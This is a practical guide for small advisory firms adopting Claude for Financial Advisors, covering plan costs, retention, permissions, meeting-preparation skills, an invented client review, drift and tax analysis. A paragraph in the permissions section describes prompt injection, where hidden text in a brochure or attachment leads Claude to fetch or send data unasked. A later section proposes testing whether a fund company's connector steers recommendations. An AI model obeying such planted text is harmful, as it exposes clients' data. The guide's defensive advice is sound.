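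Anthropic may store data even when it doesn't train on it. Some business customers have a separate agreement, called zero data retention, under which Anthropic doesn't keep what they send or receive except as needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. Anthropic must approve each agreement, so buying Enterprise seats isn't enough to get one.

In June 2026 Anthropic restricted zero data retention agreements for its most capable models. Starting with Fable 5, it kept data for 30 days because some misuse, such as a cyberattack spread across many accounts, can be detected only by comparing activity over time. The change affected only organisations that had these agreements. Anthropic already stored what people on personal plans typed.

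Many customers in regulated industries found the 30-day rule difficult to accept, and at the start of September Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. A customer can keep the stored data in its own account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under its own encryption keys. The Stack reported that customers must still store the data, because Anthropic's automated systems check it for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords. Alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the data. Eligible customers could go back to zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready.

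Anthropic doesn't charge for the safeguards, but the cloud company charges for storage. The customer also needs someone to deal with the alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn. Firms have to apply, and Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that completing the form doesn't guarantee access.

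Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers and consulted the security chiefs of the largest US banks, among others. A ten-person RIA will probably get little from it. Such a firm probably never had zero data retention, so the June rule didn't affect it, and it may have nobody to read the alerts. The ordinary retention setting on Enterprise is more useful to it, because the firm can choose how long Claude keeps data instead of accepting Anthropic's standard period, as it must on Team.

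### Why partners recommend Enterprise, and why small firms object

Danny Lohrfink, co-founder of Wealth.com, told Cohen that Anthropic was encouraging advisers to use enterprise plans rather than individual licences because they offer more privacy and security. Alison Dooher of Schwab also recommended Enterprise, for its compliance and security features. But she said Schwab had asked advisers only to use "one of the commercial plans", which would include Team, and Lohrfink was comparing enterprise plans only with individual licences. A firm that moves from Pro to Team gets central administration, and Anthropic excludes its data from training by default. Enterprise mainly adds audit logs, role-based permissions and control over data retention.

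Tyrone Ross runs two companies that use different plans. Staff at 401 Financial, a small RIA, have individual plans, while Turnqey Labs, a crypto technology company, has Enterprise and does its research much faster as a result. Ross expected this difference to be the "sticking point" for smaller advisers and wasn't sure how well the product would work for them without Enterprise. The plugin's basic parts are available on the cheaper plans, so a small firm is more likely to run into usage limits and missing controls than to be unable to run the plugin.

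Steinberg objects to the total cost. The $8,400 to $14,400 doesn't include training, configuring the connectors, or deciding what the compliance skill should check. It also comes on top of the roughly seven programs Anthropic estimates the average adviser already uses. Steinberg's company advises RIAs on AI, so it may benefit if firms think this work is difficult, but someone at the firm does have to do it.

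The 20-seat minimum makes Enterprise especially expensive for the smallest firms. A firm with three advisers would pay $133 per adviser per month for the seats alone. About two thirds of the RIAs that use Schwab, some 11,000 firms, manage less than $100 million, and they typically have fewer than 20 advisers, according to Cohen.

Schwab responded with a $4,800 credit for RIAs that newly signed up for Enterprise by 30 November. The credit was enough to pay for 20 seats for a year, including any left empty, and Dooher said it was meant to roughly offset the seat cost for smaller firms. Firms still had to pay for tokens and do the set-up work. Those that sign up after the deadline can ask Schwab whether it will repeat the offer.

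Cohen wrote in September that smaller firms would probably have to choose plans with higher costs per user, but a standard Team seat costs $20 a month when the firm pays yearly, the same as an Enterprise seat. If the six-adviser firm in the earlier example also had three assistants, nine standard Team seats would cost it $2,160 a year with some usage included. Enterprise would cost it $4,800 a year, with all usage charged on top.

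This firm could start with two or three Team seats on monthly billing, after checking whether Team also has a seat minimum. At $25 each, three seats would cost $75 for the first month, whereas Enterprise requires a year's commitment. The firm would have good reason to move to Enterprise if its compliance officer decides that it can't supervise its staff properly without an audit log. A firm with 20 or more users would have no empty Enterprise seats to pay for, so its choice depends mostly on how much its advisers use Claude.

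### Settings to make before connecting client records

The firm should first connect only the systems it needs for the workflow it is testing. For meeting briefs, that might mean the portfolio platform, the planning tool and the meeting notes, but not the archive of clients' tax returns. Each person should sign in with their own account, because a shared login with full access would let an intern use Claude to read everything a partner can.

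If a supplier offers a read-only connection, as Zocks does and Schwab plans to, the firm should use it. For programs where Claude can change data, such as a CRM, the firm can start by having Claude draft notes for an assistant to paste in. This takes a minute or two per meeting and keeps mistakes out of the client record while the firm learns how common they are.

If the firm later lets Claude write to the CRM, it should keep the approval step. Nolan reports that Claude asks before acting by default, but that users can let it continue and check in only when something needs closer review. The approval step helps only if the adviser reads the note before approving it, and after dozens of harmless requests many people will click without reading. A firm can reduce this risk by letting Claude read without asking, while requiring approval for every email and every change to a client record.

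Documents from outside the firm are another risk because Claude takes its instructions as text. A fund brochure or email attachment can contain text that looks like an instruction, sometimes where a human reader won't notice it. Claude might follow it and look up or send something the adviser never asked for. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and no setting completely prevents it. The firm can limit the damage by keeping jobs that read unfamiliar documents separate from jobs that can send messages or change records. If a permission request appears for something unrelated to the task, the adviser should refuse it and tell whoever looks after security.

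The administrator also needs to review new features, because some give Claude more access. Anthropic's November changes included computer use, a test feature for Team and Enterprise that lets Claude see a user's screen and work in the desktop programs the user allows. An adviser might want it for a program with no connector, but it could also undo the protection of a read-only connection, since Claude might be able to make changes on screen that it can't make through the connector. Another new feature lets Claude send files to connected programs and save files from them, but on the business plans it stays off until an owner of the firm's account turns it on. By contrast, a new version of projects, in which users give Claude a series of related jobs in one conversation, starts turning on by default for eligible Team organisations on 9 December 2026, unless an owner chooses to keep it disabled.

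## Preparing for a client meeting and following it up

Once a firm has set up its subscription and permissions, it can start running the skills. Client meetings are a sensible first use because advisers hold several every week and usually know the household well enough to notice a mistake.

### The eight launch skills

Reports of the launch describe eight kinds of work, which probably match the plugin's eight skills. The Argentine news site iProUP (2026) lists seven of them in *Anthropic lanza Claude para asesores financieros y se conecta con BlackRock y Schwab*. Blanco's account describes the eighth, an estate and tax briefing.

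| Kind of work | What Claude does |
|---|---|
| Meeting preparation | Gathers the firm's information about a household and drafts a brief and an agenda |
| Client summary | Condenses a client's records into a short overview |
| Meeting follow-up | Turns notes or a transcript into a summary, a draft letter and next steps for the CRM |
| Finding new clients | Drafts messages to people who might become clients |
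| Portfolio review | Compares holdings with the target mix and looks for drift and oversized positions |
| Alternative investments | Analyses investments such as private funds |
| Estate and tax briefing | Compares the estate plan with account owners and beneficiaries, and lists questions raised by the last tax return |
| Compliance review | Checks marketing material against the Marketing Rule |

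Anthropic may divide the work differently. For example, Professional Adviser lists follow-ups and CRM updates as separate workflows, and the client summary could be part of the meeting brief. An adviser can find the exact names by typing "/" in Claude or, according to Anthropic's *Install financial services plugins for Cowork*, by clicking the "+" button.

### What a skill file contains

A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, holds instructions in ordinary English. The folder can also contain reference documents, templates and scripts. A script is a short program that does a calculation the same way every time, so it suits sums that the model might get wrong. Anthropic compares a skill to an onboarding guide in its *skill creator*, a skill for writing other skills. The comparison is useful because SKILL.md has to explain what a capable new employee wouldn't know about how the firm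 works.

The file begins with a short description of the skill. Claude reads only the name and description of each installed skill until a request seems to match one, and then it reads the rest of that file. For example, the description of *Client Review Prep*, a skill in Anthropic's earlier wealth management plugin, covers performance, asset allocation, talking points and action items, and mentions quarterly reviews. If a firm has installed both that plugin and the September one, a request to "get me ready for Thursday's review" could match a skill in either, so an advisor can type the command to choose between them.

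In the first step of Client Review Prep, Anthropic instructs Claude to "gather or look up" the household's members, account types, total assets and stage of life. Claude also needs the date of the last meeting, any unfinished tasks, and the investment policy statement, which sets out the client's target mix of investments, tolerance for risk and any restrictions. In the second step, Claude makes a table of investment returns for each account and for the whole household, over periods from the current quarter to the full life of the account.

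The first step lists the facts Claude needs but doesn't specify which program should supply each one. Firms with different software can therefore use the skill, but two programs may hold different values for the same fact. For example, a household's total assets might appear in Orion, which updates overnight, and in a CRM field last edited in 2024. Unless the firm specifies the source, Claude could use either figure.

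The newer "/pre-meeting" skill may follow different steps. Before anyone runs it, the person at the firm responsible for it should read the file and look for the sources it lists, the format of the brief and any point where Claude must stop for approval. If there is no such point, the firm can add one. But Claude may occasionally fail to follow a written instruction to stop, so the firm should also keep the approval settings on.

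### From the command to the brief

After the adviser types "run /pre-meeting" and the client's name, Claude has to find the household in each program. This can be difficult because a couple may be listed as two separate contacts in Wealthbox, and the same person may appear under a nickname in one place and a full legal name in another.

Claude then collects the material, which in the InvestmentNews example consists of performance figures, projections and meeting notes. Finance.ua's *Anthropic запустила Claude для фінансових радників*, which summarises Anthropic's announcement, adds recent movements of money and questions left open at the previous meeting. These two additions are probably the most useful. Most advisers remember roughly how a client's portfolio has done, but it's easy to forget that the client asked about long-term care insurance in the spring and never got an answer.

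Finally, Claude writes the brief and a proposed agenda. Up to this point it has only read information, so a mistake can't yet do harm outside the draft.

After the meeting, Claude works from the transcript or notes. According to Finance.ua, it produces a short summary, a draft letter to the client and a list of next steps for the CRM. Follow-up carries more risk than preparation, because the letter goes to the client and colleagues will act on the next steps.

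### An invented example: the Hallorans' annual review

The household, the firm and all of Claude's drafts in this example are fictional.

Maureen Halloran is 62 and her husband Tom is 64. They have $1.9 million in a joint brokerage account and two individual retirement accounts (IRAs). Their adviser's firm uses Orion, MoneyGuide, Wealthbox and Zocks, all of which have connectors. The couple's son, also called Thomas Halloran, is a client of the firm with his own accounts.

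The annual review is on Thursday 12 November. On Tuesday the adviser types "run /pre-meeting" and adds "Maureen and Tom Halloran, annual review on Thursday". Claude's draft includes these six statements.

| Statement in the draft | Source | What the adviser does |
|---|---|---|
| The portfolio is worth $1,900,000, up 8.1% this year | Orion, 9 November | Keeps it |
| Tom withdrew $60,000 from his IRA | Orion, 18 September | Keeps it and plans to ask what the money was for |
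| The plan has an 84% chance of lasting until age 95 | MoneyGuide, 3 March | Runs a new projection |
| Tom wants to retire next summer, at 65 | Zocks, call on 14 May | Moves it to the top of the agenda |
| Maureen hasn't updated the beneficiary on her IRA | Wealthbox, task from 14 May | Sends her the form before the meeting |
| Tom is saving for his daughter's college fees | Wealthbox, note from 2 October | Deletes it |

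Claude correctly copied the 84% from MoneyGuide's March result. This is the share of simulated market outcomes in which the couple's money lasts. But the March plan assumed Tom would work until 67. Two months later he told the adviser he wanted to stop at 65, and in September he took out $60,000. All three facts appear in different parts of the draft, and Claude hasn't connected them. When the adviser updates the retirement date and balance in MoneyGuide, the result falls to 71%.

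Claude's agenda began with investment performance and left retirement until the end, which would have been reasonable if the couple's plan were on track. The adviser therefore moves retirement to the start and cuts the discussion of performance to five minutes.

The last statement is about the wrong person. The son is saving for a daughter's college fees, and Claude took the note from his contact record. A new assistant who didn't know the family might have left the line in, and the adviser would then have told the parents something their son had said in confidence.

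The adviser approves the corrected brief and sends the couple the agenda. On Thursday Zocks records the meeting, with the Hallorans' permission. Afterwards the adviser asks Claude for a follow-up letter and a list of tasks.

| Claude's proposed task | What was said | What the adviser does |
|---|---|---|
| Compare Tom retiring at 65 and at 66, by 20 November | The adviser promised this | Approves it |
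| Get Tom's pension statement | Maureen offered to send it | Approves it |
| Sell $50,000 of funds to pay for travel | Tom said they "might" want $50,000 for travel next year | Replaces it with a reminder to ask in January |
| No task | The adviser promised to call their accountant about the tax on the $60,000 | Adds it |

The missing promise came in the middle of a conversation about the Hallorans' new roof, which the $60,000 was for. Claude's summary mentions the roof and the accountant, but the task list leaves out the promise.

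The draft letter has the same two faults as the task list. It tells the couple that "as agreed" the firm will sell $50,000 of their funds, and it doesn't mention the accountant. It also calls 71% "a strong chance". Nobody said that in the meeting, and the adviser doesn't agree with it. How worried a couple should be about a 71% chance is a professional judgement, even though in the draft it looks like a choice of adjective. The adviser rewrites those passages and sends this letter on Friday:

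> Dear Maureen and Tom,
>
> Thank you for coming in yesterday. If Tom retires next summer, your plan has a 71% chance of lasting until age 95. That's lower than I would like, so I'll work out how much it would help if he worked until 66 and send you the comparison by 20 November. Maureen, could you send me Tom's pension statement for this by Tuesday, if possible?
>
> On Monday I'll call your accountant about the tax on the $60,000 you took out for the roof. You also said you might want $50,000 for travel next year. We haven't decided anything about that, and I'll ask you again in January.

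Claude then shows the adviser the note and the tasks it proposes to file in Wealthbox. If the connector turns out not to accept changes, an assistant can paste both in. The adviser checks the wording and, because there are two Thomas Hallorans, opens the contact record to confirm it is the father's.

### Where the adviser has to approve

The adviser in the example approved Claude's work three times: before using the brief, before sending the letter and before filing the CRM entries. According to iProUP, Anthropic's rule is that professionals should review and approve client communications, investment decisions and anything else subject to regulation.

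The letter clearly falls under that rule. So does the brief, even though it stays inside the firm, because the adviser will repeat its contents to the client a day or two later. CRM entries are the easiest to approve without careful checking, because they are short and dull and come last, when the adviser already has another meeting to prepare for. But colleagues who weren't in the room will treat them as instructions.

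It therefore makes sense to approve the letter and the CRM entries separately. If a single button approves both, an adviser who has read the letter carefully may approve the entries without opening them. Each approval should also apply only to the version the adviser has read. If the adviser asks Claude to make an approved letter friendlier, Claude may change more than the tone, so the adviser needs to read the new version in full.

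### Common mistakes and their signs

iProUP warns that information from Claude may be wrong or out of date, and that the adviser should check the sources and the client's circumstances before relying on it. Nobody seems to have published error rates for the meeting skills. Still, the way they work makes some mistakes likely, and most of these leave signs that an adviser can learn to look for.

A stale balance usually comes from a system outside Claude. Suppose the overnight feed from the custodian to Orion had failed for Tom's IRA on 17 September. Orion would still show a figure for the account, and Claude would copy it. Ignoring market movements, the brief would put the portfolio at $1,960,000 and leave out the withdrawal. An adviser can spot the stale balance if every balance has a date, because one account's date will be weeks behind the others. Without dates, the best clue is a total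 that doesn't reflect a payment the adviser knows about.

When Claude mixes up two people, the draft often contains a detail that doesn't fit, such as the wrong employer or a child the couple don't have. The obvious risk is a parent and child with the same name, but Claude can also confuse divorced couples, since old records may still treat them as one household. The mistake is harder to notice when the details are plausible. If Tom's son had been saving for a new car instead of a daughter's education, the adviser might have believed the note.

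A missing promise is hard to notice because nothing in the draft looks wrong. The adviser can compare Claude's summary with its task list, since a subject in the summary with no matching task may be an omission. That check would have caught the call to the accountant, but not a promise made at the door after the recording had stopped. It is better for the adviser to write down the promises straight after the meeting, before opening the draft. This takes about a minute and works better than trying to remember what is missing while reading a well-written letter.

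Invented tasks often come from real remarks. People think aloud in meetings, and a program that condenses an hour's conversation into a few lines can turn "we might", "we should probably" or "one day we'd like to" into a decision. The adviser should be suspicious of the word "agreed" and of any task that no particular person has taken on. For each doubtful task, the adviser can ask Claude which sentence it came from and then find that sentence in the transcript, because Claude may misquote it.

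A wrong entry in the CRM can mislead colleagues as well as Claude. If "sell $50,000 of funds" had reached Wealthbox, an employee who handles trades might have sold the funds, and the Hallorans could have owed tax on the gain. Next November, Claude might also report, citing the firm's own CRM, that the couple had set money aside for travel. Signs of a wrong entry include a task that no one remembers creating, two slightly different notes of the same meeting, and a note dated on a day the client had no appointment.

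The firm has to correct the entry itself, because correcting only next year's brief would leave the error in place for the brief after that. It then has to look for anything that came from the entry, such as a reminder or an email to the client. This is much easier if every note Claude drafts includes the name of the person who checked it and the date.

### Adapting a skill to the firm

A firm can prevent some of these mistakes by editing the skill. Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skill for Claude* describes three things that help when a skill produces documents: a style guide, a template and a checklist for Claude to go through before it finishes. The template can be the firm's existing agenda, saved in the skill's folder.

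The Hallorans' adviser might add these instructions to the firm's copies of the two meeting skills:

- Use the attached one-page template. Put the client's own questions first and performance last.
- Take balances only from Orion, and give the date of each one.
- If the client's plans have changed since the last MoneyGuide projection, say so next to the projection.
- Match people by date of birth as well as name. If two records could fit, ask which one is right.
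- List a task only if somebody in the meeting agreed to do it, and quote the sentence.
- Show each CRM entry and wait for approval before filing it.

All but the first address a mistake that happened in the example or could easily have happened. They are also specific enough for someone to check whether Claude followed them, unlike an instruction such as "be accurate". But a firm shouldn't add a rule after every small annoyance, because Claude can overlook an instruction in a long file and the firm pays for it to read the whole file each time.

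The firm should give the edited skill its own name, such as "/annual-review", and its own description. Otherwise Claude may run Anthropic's version when the adviser expects the firm's. Someone can test the new version on a few past meetings for which the firm still has the notes and the letter it sent, before an administrator distributes it to everyone.

### Prebuilt, edited or from a partner

A firm can use Anthropic's prebuilt skill on the first day, and Anthropic maintains it. Its main weakness is that Anthropic wrote it for every kind of advisory firm, so a firm that does quarterly calls with retired clients would start from the same instructions as one that advises business owners.

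Anthropic expects firms to edit its skills. The Daily Upside reported that Peter Nolan, its head of asset and wealth management, called the company's earlier wealth management plugins "building blocks" and wrote of the firms using them, "They own what they build." But a firm that edits a skill also has to maintain its own version. If Anthropic later improves the original, somebody at the firm will probably have to copy the improvement into that version.

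Betterment considers this upkeep the hard part. It argues that a motivated firm can set up meeting preparation fairly easily with free skill files, but that the files go out of date as soon as the rules or the firm's procedures change. If nobody is in charge of them, the workflow can stop matching how the firm works without anyone noticing. Betterment has a commercial reason to stress the difficulty, but its warning is fair for any skill that contains tax thresholds or compliance wording. A meeting template needs updating less often, mainly when the firm changes a program or its review process, so one named employee could probably maintain it by rereading the file twice a year.

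A partner's skill makes most sense when that partner's program holds nearly everything the job needs, as with the Zocks plugin that Almazora describes. Zocks knows how it stores its records of client conversations and has good reason to update the skills when the format changes. For the Hallorans, the plugin's household review could well have found Tom's wish to retire at 65. It would have been much less likely to show that the MoneyGuide projection still used 67, unless someone had said so in a recorded meeting.

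Most firms would do well to run the prebuilt skill for a few weeks before customizing it, and to list the corrections their advisers make. If three advisers keep moving performance to the end of the agenda, the firm can make that change in its own version. If the list is nearly empty, the firm can keep using the prebuilt skill and avoid having to maintain a custom one.

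## Reviewing portfolios, taxes and estates

A mistake in a portfolio or tax review can cost the client more than a mistake in a meeting brief, because the review may lead to a sale that triggers tax. The portfolio skill and the estate and tax skill also depend more on arithmetic, one of Claude's weaker points, and on data from companies that sell funds.

### How the portfolio skill measures drift

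To measure drift, Claude sorts the household's holdings into asset classes, such as US shares or bonds, and compares each class's percentage of the total with its target. Firms commonly act only when drift exceeds a set limit of three to five percentage points, since trading can trigger tax and the market may close a small gap by itself.

Sorting holdings into asset classes is easy to get wrong. Suppose a household with $2 million has $200,000 in a balanced fund that holds 60% shares and 40% bonds. If Claude counts the whole fund as shares, it overstates the household's allocation to shares by $80,000, or four percentage points, which could be enough to trigger a trade. Portfolio platforms usually classify each fund already, and a firm should tell Claude to use that classification.

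The skill measures drift. *The Wealth Management Stack*, a directory page on skillmd.pages.dev, also lists a skill for rebalancing, which means trading back to the target mix, and another for tax-loss harvesting, which means selling an investment that has lost value so that the loss reduces the tax on gains elsewhere. A firm that installs these too may get proposed trades along with the drift report.

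### A drift review that misses an account

In this invented example, a couple have $2,000,000 with their advisor's firm, including $1,340,000 in shares. Their target is 60% in shares, give or take five percentage points. They also have $200,000 in a bond account at another company, and Claude can't see that account.

| | What Claude sees | With the outside bond account |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | $1,340,000 | $1,340,000 |
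| Whole portfolio | $2,000,000 | $2,200,000 |
| Percentage in shares | 67% | 60.9% |
| Outside the band of 55% to 65%? | Yes | No |
| Sale needed to return to target | $140,000 | None, because the portfolio is within the band |

Claude would correctly report that the portfolio it can see is two points outside the band. But if the adviser sold $140,000 of shares and bought bonds, the couple would have 54.5% in shares counting the outside account, which is below the band. A later review that included that account might recommend buying shares back. Even about $62,000 in bonds in the outside account would have been enough to bring the couple back inside the band.

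The tax on the sale depends on the cost basis, which is roughly what the couple paid for the shares. If the shares sell for more than that, the difference is a capital gain. The table assumes the shares are in an ordinary taxable account, the couple have owned them for more than a year, and they pay 15% federal tax on the gain and no state tax.

| Cost basis of the shares sold | Capital gain | Tax |
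|---|---|---|
| $126,000 | $14,000 | $2,100 |
| $70,000 | $70,000 | $10,500 |
| $28,000 | $112,000 | $16,800 |

The couple would have paid some of this tax eventually. If they would otherwise have sold the same shares five years later, the needless sale costs them only the use of the tax money for those five years. But if they would have kept the shares for life, their heirs could generally have used the value at death as the new cost basis, and nobody would have paid tax on the gain before then.

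If the couple do need to reduce their shares, the adviser can often sell inside an IRA, where a sale triggers no immediate tax. A drift figure for the whole household doesn't show which account to sell from, so the adviser needs to check each account and its cost basis first.

Some firms exclude held-away assets and set a target only for the money they manage. For those firms, 67% is the right figure and the couple are outside the band. The investment policy statement should specify which rule applies, and the firm should put the same rule in the skill.

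### Looking for accounts held elsewhere

The easiest check is to ask the couple before any trade whether they have money anywhere else. Zocks's search for held-away assets can help, but only if someone has mentioned the account in a recorded meeting.

Tax records are another source. In November, *TaxStatus, Nitrogen plug into Claude and ChatGPT in advisor AI push* (Almazora, 2026) reported that new connectors bring data from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, into AI assistants. TaxStatus, which supplies the data, says it uses records the IRS already holds, so a firm doesn't need questionnaires, scanned documents or the client's logins (Bramwell, 2026, *TaxStatus Rolls Out New Capabilities*).

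How well this works depends on the type of account. If the couple's outside bonds are in a taxable account and pay 4%, the couple earn $8,000 of interest a year, which the other company reports to the IRS. An adviser who sees that interest on the tax return and can't match it to a known account has good reason to ask about it. If the bonds are in a former employer's 401(k) retirement account, the couple owe no tax on the interest until they withdraw money. If they don't add or withdraw any, their tax records may not show the account at all.

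### Moving a portfolio at low tax cost

New clients often arrive with funds and shares that don't fit the firm's preferred portfolio. Selling everything at once would be simple, but it would realise every gain, so the client would owe tax on all of them.

55ip's tool helps an adviser plan a more gradual move. According to EconoTimes' *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Plans 55ip Tax Tools for Claude* (2026), it produces a "Tax Transition Proposal" from the client's investment preferences and tax budget, and lets the adviser compare several levels of realised gains. The tool can't place trades, and only existing 55ip clients can use it. Michael Camp of 55ip told Rogers that it would be the first tax transition skill in Claude for Financial Advisors. He said it was already available, but Anthropic's listing gave no start date.

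Suppose a new client has $500,000 of old holdings with $150,000 of unrealised gains. At a 15% tax rate, selling everything this year would cost $22,500 in tax. If the client is willing to pay $6,000 this year, the adviser can realise $40,000 of gains. The adviser would normally start with holdings that have lost money or gained little, because selling them frees the most money to reinvest for the least tax. The adviser can sell the rest in later years.

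The slower plan saves tax but can leave the client with more risk. If $200,000 of the old holdings is in one technology company, keeping most of it for three years leaves the client exposed to that company's share price, and a 20% fall would cost $40,000. The software can calculate the tax for each plan, but the adviser and the client have to decide how much risk the saving is worth.

Under the wash sale rule, a client who sells an investment at a loss can't claim that loss for now if they buy the same or a nearly identical investment within 30 days before or after the sale. A held-away account that automatically reinvests dividends in the same fund can trigger this rule without the adviser knowing.

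### Tax questions in Wealth.com

Users of Wealth.com, who work at 2,500 RIAs and brokerages, can activate its connector at no extra charge, according to Cohen and Wealth.com's *September 2026 Wealth.com Updates* (2026). Some tax scenarios require a separate Tax Planning licence.

One of the company's example questions is "What would this client owe on a $200,000 Roth conversion this year?" Clients usually haven't yet paid income tax on the money in a traditional IRA. In a Roth conversion, the client moves some of that money into a Roth IRA, pays tax on it now and can normally make tax-free withdrawals in retirement. This tends to make sense if the client's tax rate is lower now than it will be later.

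The tax rate rises with income, so the size of the conversion matters. Suppose a couple can add $50,000 of income taxed at 22%, and then another $190,000 at 24%, before the rate jumps to 32%. A $200,000 conversion would cost them $47,000 in tax. A $300,000 conversion would cost $75,800, with the last $60,000 taxed at 32%. Wealth.com suggests comparing several amounts to find where the extra tax stops being worth it.

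Before running the comparison, an adviser can remove income from one-time events, such as the sale of a business, that would make the client's normal income look too high. The software can also apply a new year's tax rules to the last filed return. For a prospective client who hasn't shared a return, it can make a first estimate from assumptions shown in the result. The adviser should also ask which costs the calculation leaves out, such as the higher Medicare premiums a retired client may pay two years after a large conversion.

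The same conversation can cover charitable giving, another of Wealth.com's uses. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The client can usually deduct a contribution in the year they make it, and can recommend later which charities should receive the money. A couple who give $10,000 a year could contribute five years' gifts in the year of a large Roth conversion, when the deduction may be worth more. If they give shares that have risen a lot, they also avoid the capital gains tax on them, though there are limits on the deduction.

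Danny Lohrfink of Wealth.com told Cohen that an adviser might ask Claude which tax and estate points to consider after the last client meeting, and add "please quantify". Claude would then look at the most recent conversation. It picks out what seems relevant from what the client said, and the tax engine calculates the amounts. The adviser may get a precise answer to a question the client never really raised, so it's worth checking the choice of topics as well as the figures.

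### Wills, trusts and beneficiaries

For most households, an estate review is mainly about who will receive what and who can make decisions. LPL's *Tax Strategy* puts the amount a person can leave without owing federal estate tax at $15 million, or $30 million for a couple. Some states tax much smaller estates.

Wealth.com's main example is a prospective client who sends several hundred pages of estate documents shortly before a first meeting. They include a will, a power of attorney, a health care directive, and a revocable trust from 2016 with an amendment from 2021. A revocable trust holds the client's assets, and the client can change it while alive. The adviser can ask what happens when the first spouse dies, when the children gain control of their inheritance, or who takes over as trustee and manages the trust. Each answer comes with a page reference, which also shows whether the wording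 is in the original trust or the amendment.

The adviser can also ask which issues are worth raising. Wealth.com's examples include a trustee who can't act without a second trustee's agreement and an amendment that the family relies on but may never have signed. An adviser who finds an unsigned page should refer the client to a lawyer, since a signed copy may exist elsewhere.

Beneficiary forms need special attention because they normally override the will. Suppose a woman's will leaves everything to her husband, but she named her brother on the form for her $400,000 IRA before the couple met. When she dies, the custodian will generally pay the brother. Claude can find the conflict by comparing the two documents. The adviser should then confirm the beneficiary with the custodian, because the firm's copy of the form may be out of date.

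A missing record can also look like a negative answer. If an adviser asks whether an account belongs to the trust, "no" means somebody may need to transfer it, while "not recorded" means somebody needs to find out. Wealth.com says its connector distinguishes the two. But its answers can't include an amendment that nobody uploaded, so the adviser still needs to ask the client whether anything has changed.

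### Which program did the arithmetic

Wealth.com calls its tax engine deterministic, meaning it always returns the same figures for the same inputs and tax year. Claude's arithmetic has no such guarantee, so firms should use Claude to choose the calculation and explain the result, but do the arithmetic with a calculator, a spreadsheet, a script in the skill or a partner's engine.

Connecting a partner's engine doesn't remove the risk, because Claude may do further arithmetic on the engine's results. Suppose the engine calculates that the $200,000 conversion would cost $47,000 in tax, and Claude adds that splitting it over two years would save "about $3,000". If the tax bands and the couple's other income stay the same, each half would cost $23,000, so the saving would be $1,000. Both the $47,000 and the $3,000 appear in the same paragraph, although only the first came from the engine.

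Every figure that Wealth.com's connector returns has a date and a label giving its source: the firm's records, a page in a client document, or a calculation, with the tax year and rules it used. An advisor can use these labels to sort the numbers in a draft.

| Figure in the draft | Likely source | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The portfolio is worth $2,000,000 | A record in Orion | Open Orion and compare the amount and date |
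| Shares are 67% of the portfolio | A script in the skill, or Claude | Divide the two amounts on a calculator |
| A $200,000 conversion costs $47,000 | Wealth.com's engine | Check the income, tax year and filing status it used |
| Splitting it saves about $3,000 | Claude | Have the engine run both versions |

An adviser should assume that Claude generated any unlabeled figure until someone finds its source. Claude might also copy a label onto the wrong number, so the adviser should check any figure that could lead to a trade or a tax payment against the original system. Asking Claude again is a weaker test because it can make the same mistake twice, though two different answers suggest that at least one didn't come from the engine.

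Claude can also write and run a short program to do a calculation. This makes the arithmetic reliable, but the program may still use last year's tax rates or treat the whole sale price as a gain. It also can't make up for missing information. In the drift example, 67% was the correct result for the accounts Claude could see.

### Fund companies as suppliers of analysis

BlackRock and Vanguard provide analysis through Claude and also sell funds that an adviser might choose because of that analysis. *Anthropic进军金融顾问市场* (ifeng.com, 2026), a Chinese report on the launch, noted that the product could bring the asset managers more business. It also reported that BlackRock runs about $300 billion in model portfolios. Shaw (2026), in *Advisors' reliance on model portfolios nears the $1T mark, Morningstar finds*, described a market of almost $1 trillion. If the two figures count the same kinds of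 portfolio, BlackRock has nearly a third of the market.

Jaime Magyera, who runs BlackRock's US business with wealth advisers and retirement plans, argues that advisers increasingly want to outsource some of their work. This is reasonable, because a firm with three advisers is unlikely to research funds better than a large asset manager, and its clients may value help with retirement plans more than fund research. Shaw also found that low-cost exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which investors buy and sell like shares, are the most common holding in outside companies' model portfolios.

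A company that builds a portfolio has a reason to favour its own funds, especially the more expensive ones. Shaw reported that private credit, private equity and other alternative investments are becoming more common in these portfolios, and they usually cost more. A household investing $200,000 would pay $100 a year in an ETF that charges 0.05% and $3,000 in a private fund that charges 1.5%. Vanguard is somewhat different because its funds own the company, but it still has an interest in attracting money to them.

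Advisers already face this conflict when they use a fund company's website, but there they can see whose website it is. A draft from Claude may put BlackRock's analysis next to figures from Orion without marking it as BlackRock's. The conflict can also affect the result without anyone intending it. If Claude has detailed data on BlackRock's and Vanguard's funds but none on a smaller competitor's, it may leave the competitor out. Suppliers also write the descriptions that Claude uses to decide which of their tools to call, so a flattering description could lead Claude to use a tool more often.

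J.P. Morgan Asset Management has a similar mix of roles. It owns 55ip and sells funds. It also disclosed that its parent bank, JPMorganChase, is an investor in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes. The disclosure didn't include details of the investment, and it isn't evidence that Claude favours the bank's products.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the BlackRock connector steers Claude toward BlackRock's funds. A firm or an outside researcher could run one by giving Claude the same invented household 50 times with the connector on and 50 times with it off, and counting how often it suggests those funds. A higher count with the connector on would be a warning sign, but it might only mean that Claude had more information about BlackRock's funds. The tester could then give Claude identical data on comparable funds from several companies. If Claude still chose BlackRock's funds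 more often with the connector on, and they were no cheaper or better suited to the household, that would be strong evidence of steering. Another test would be to check whether BlackRock's share of real client money rises faster at firms that use the connector than at similar firms that don't.

Until someone does this, a firm can add a rule to the skill requiring Claude, whenever it names a fund, to give the fund's yearly fee, identify the company that supplied the analysis and list two comparable funds from other companies. The adviser may still choose the BlackRock fund, but will have seen the alternatives' fees.

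### Deciding whether to trade

Anthropic leaves the advice to professionals. It released its earlier finance skills with a notice that nothing in them is investment, legal, tax or accounting advice.

The adviser first judges whether the target still suits the client. Suppose the couple in the drift example had no outside account, so that 67% of their money really was in shares. Claude could measure the seven-point gap, but the 60% target might date from when both of them were working. If one has since retired and they now live partly on the portfolio, 50% might suit them better. If a pension covers all their spending, they may be able to take more risk than the target allows.

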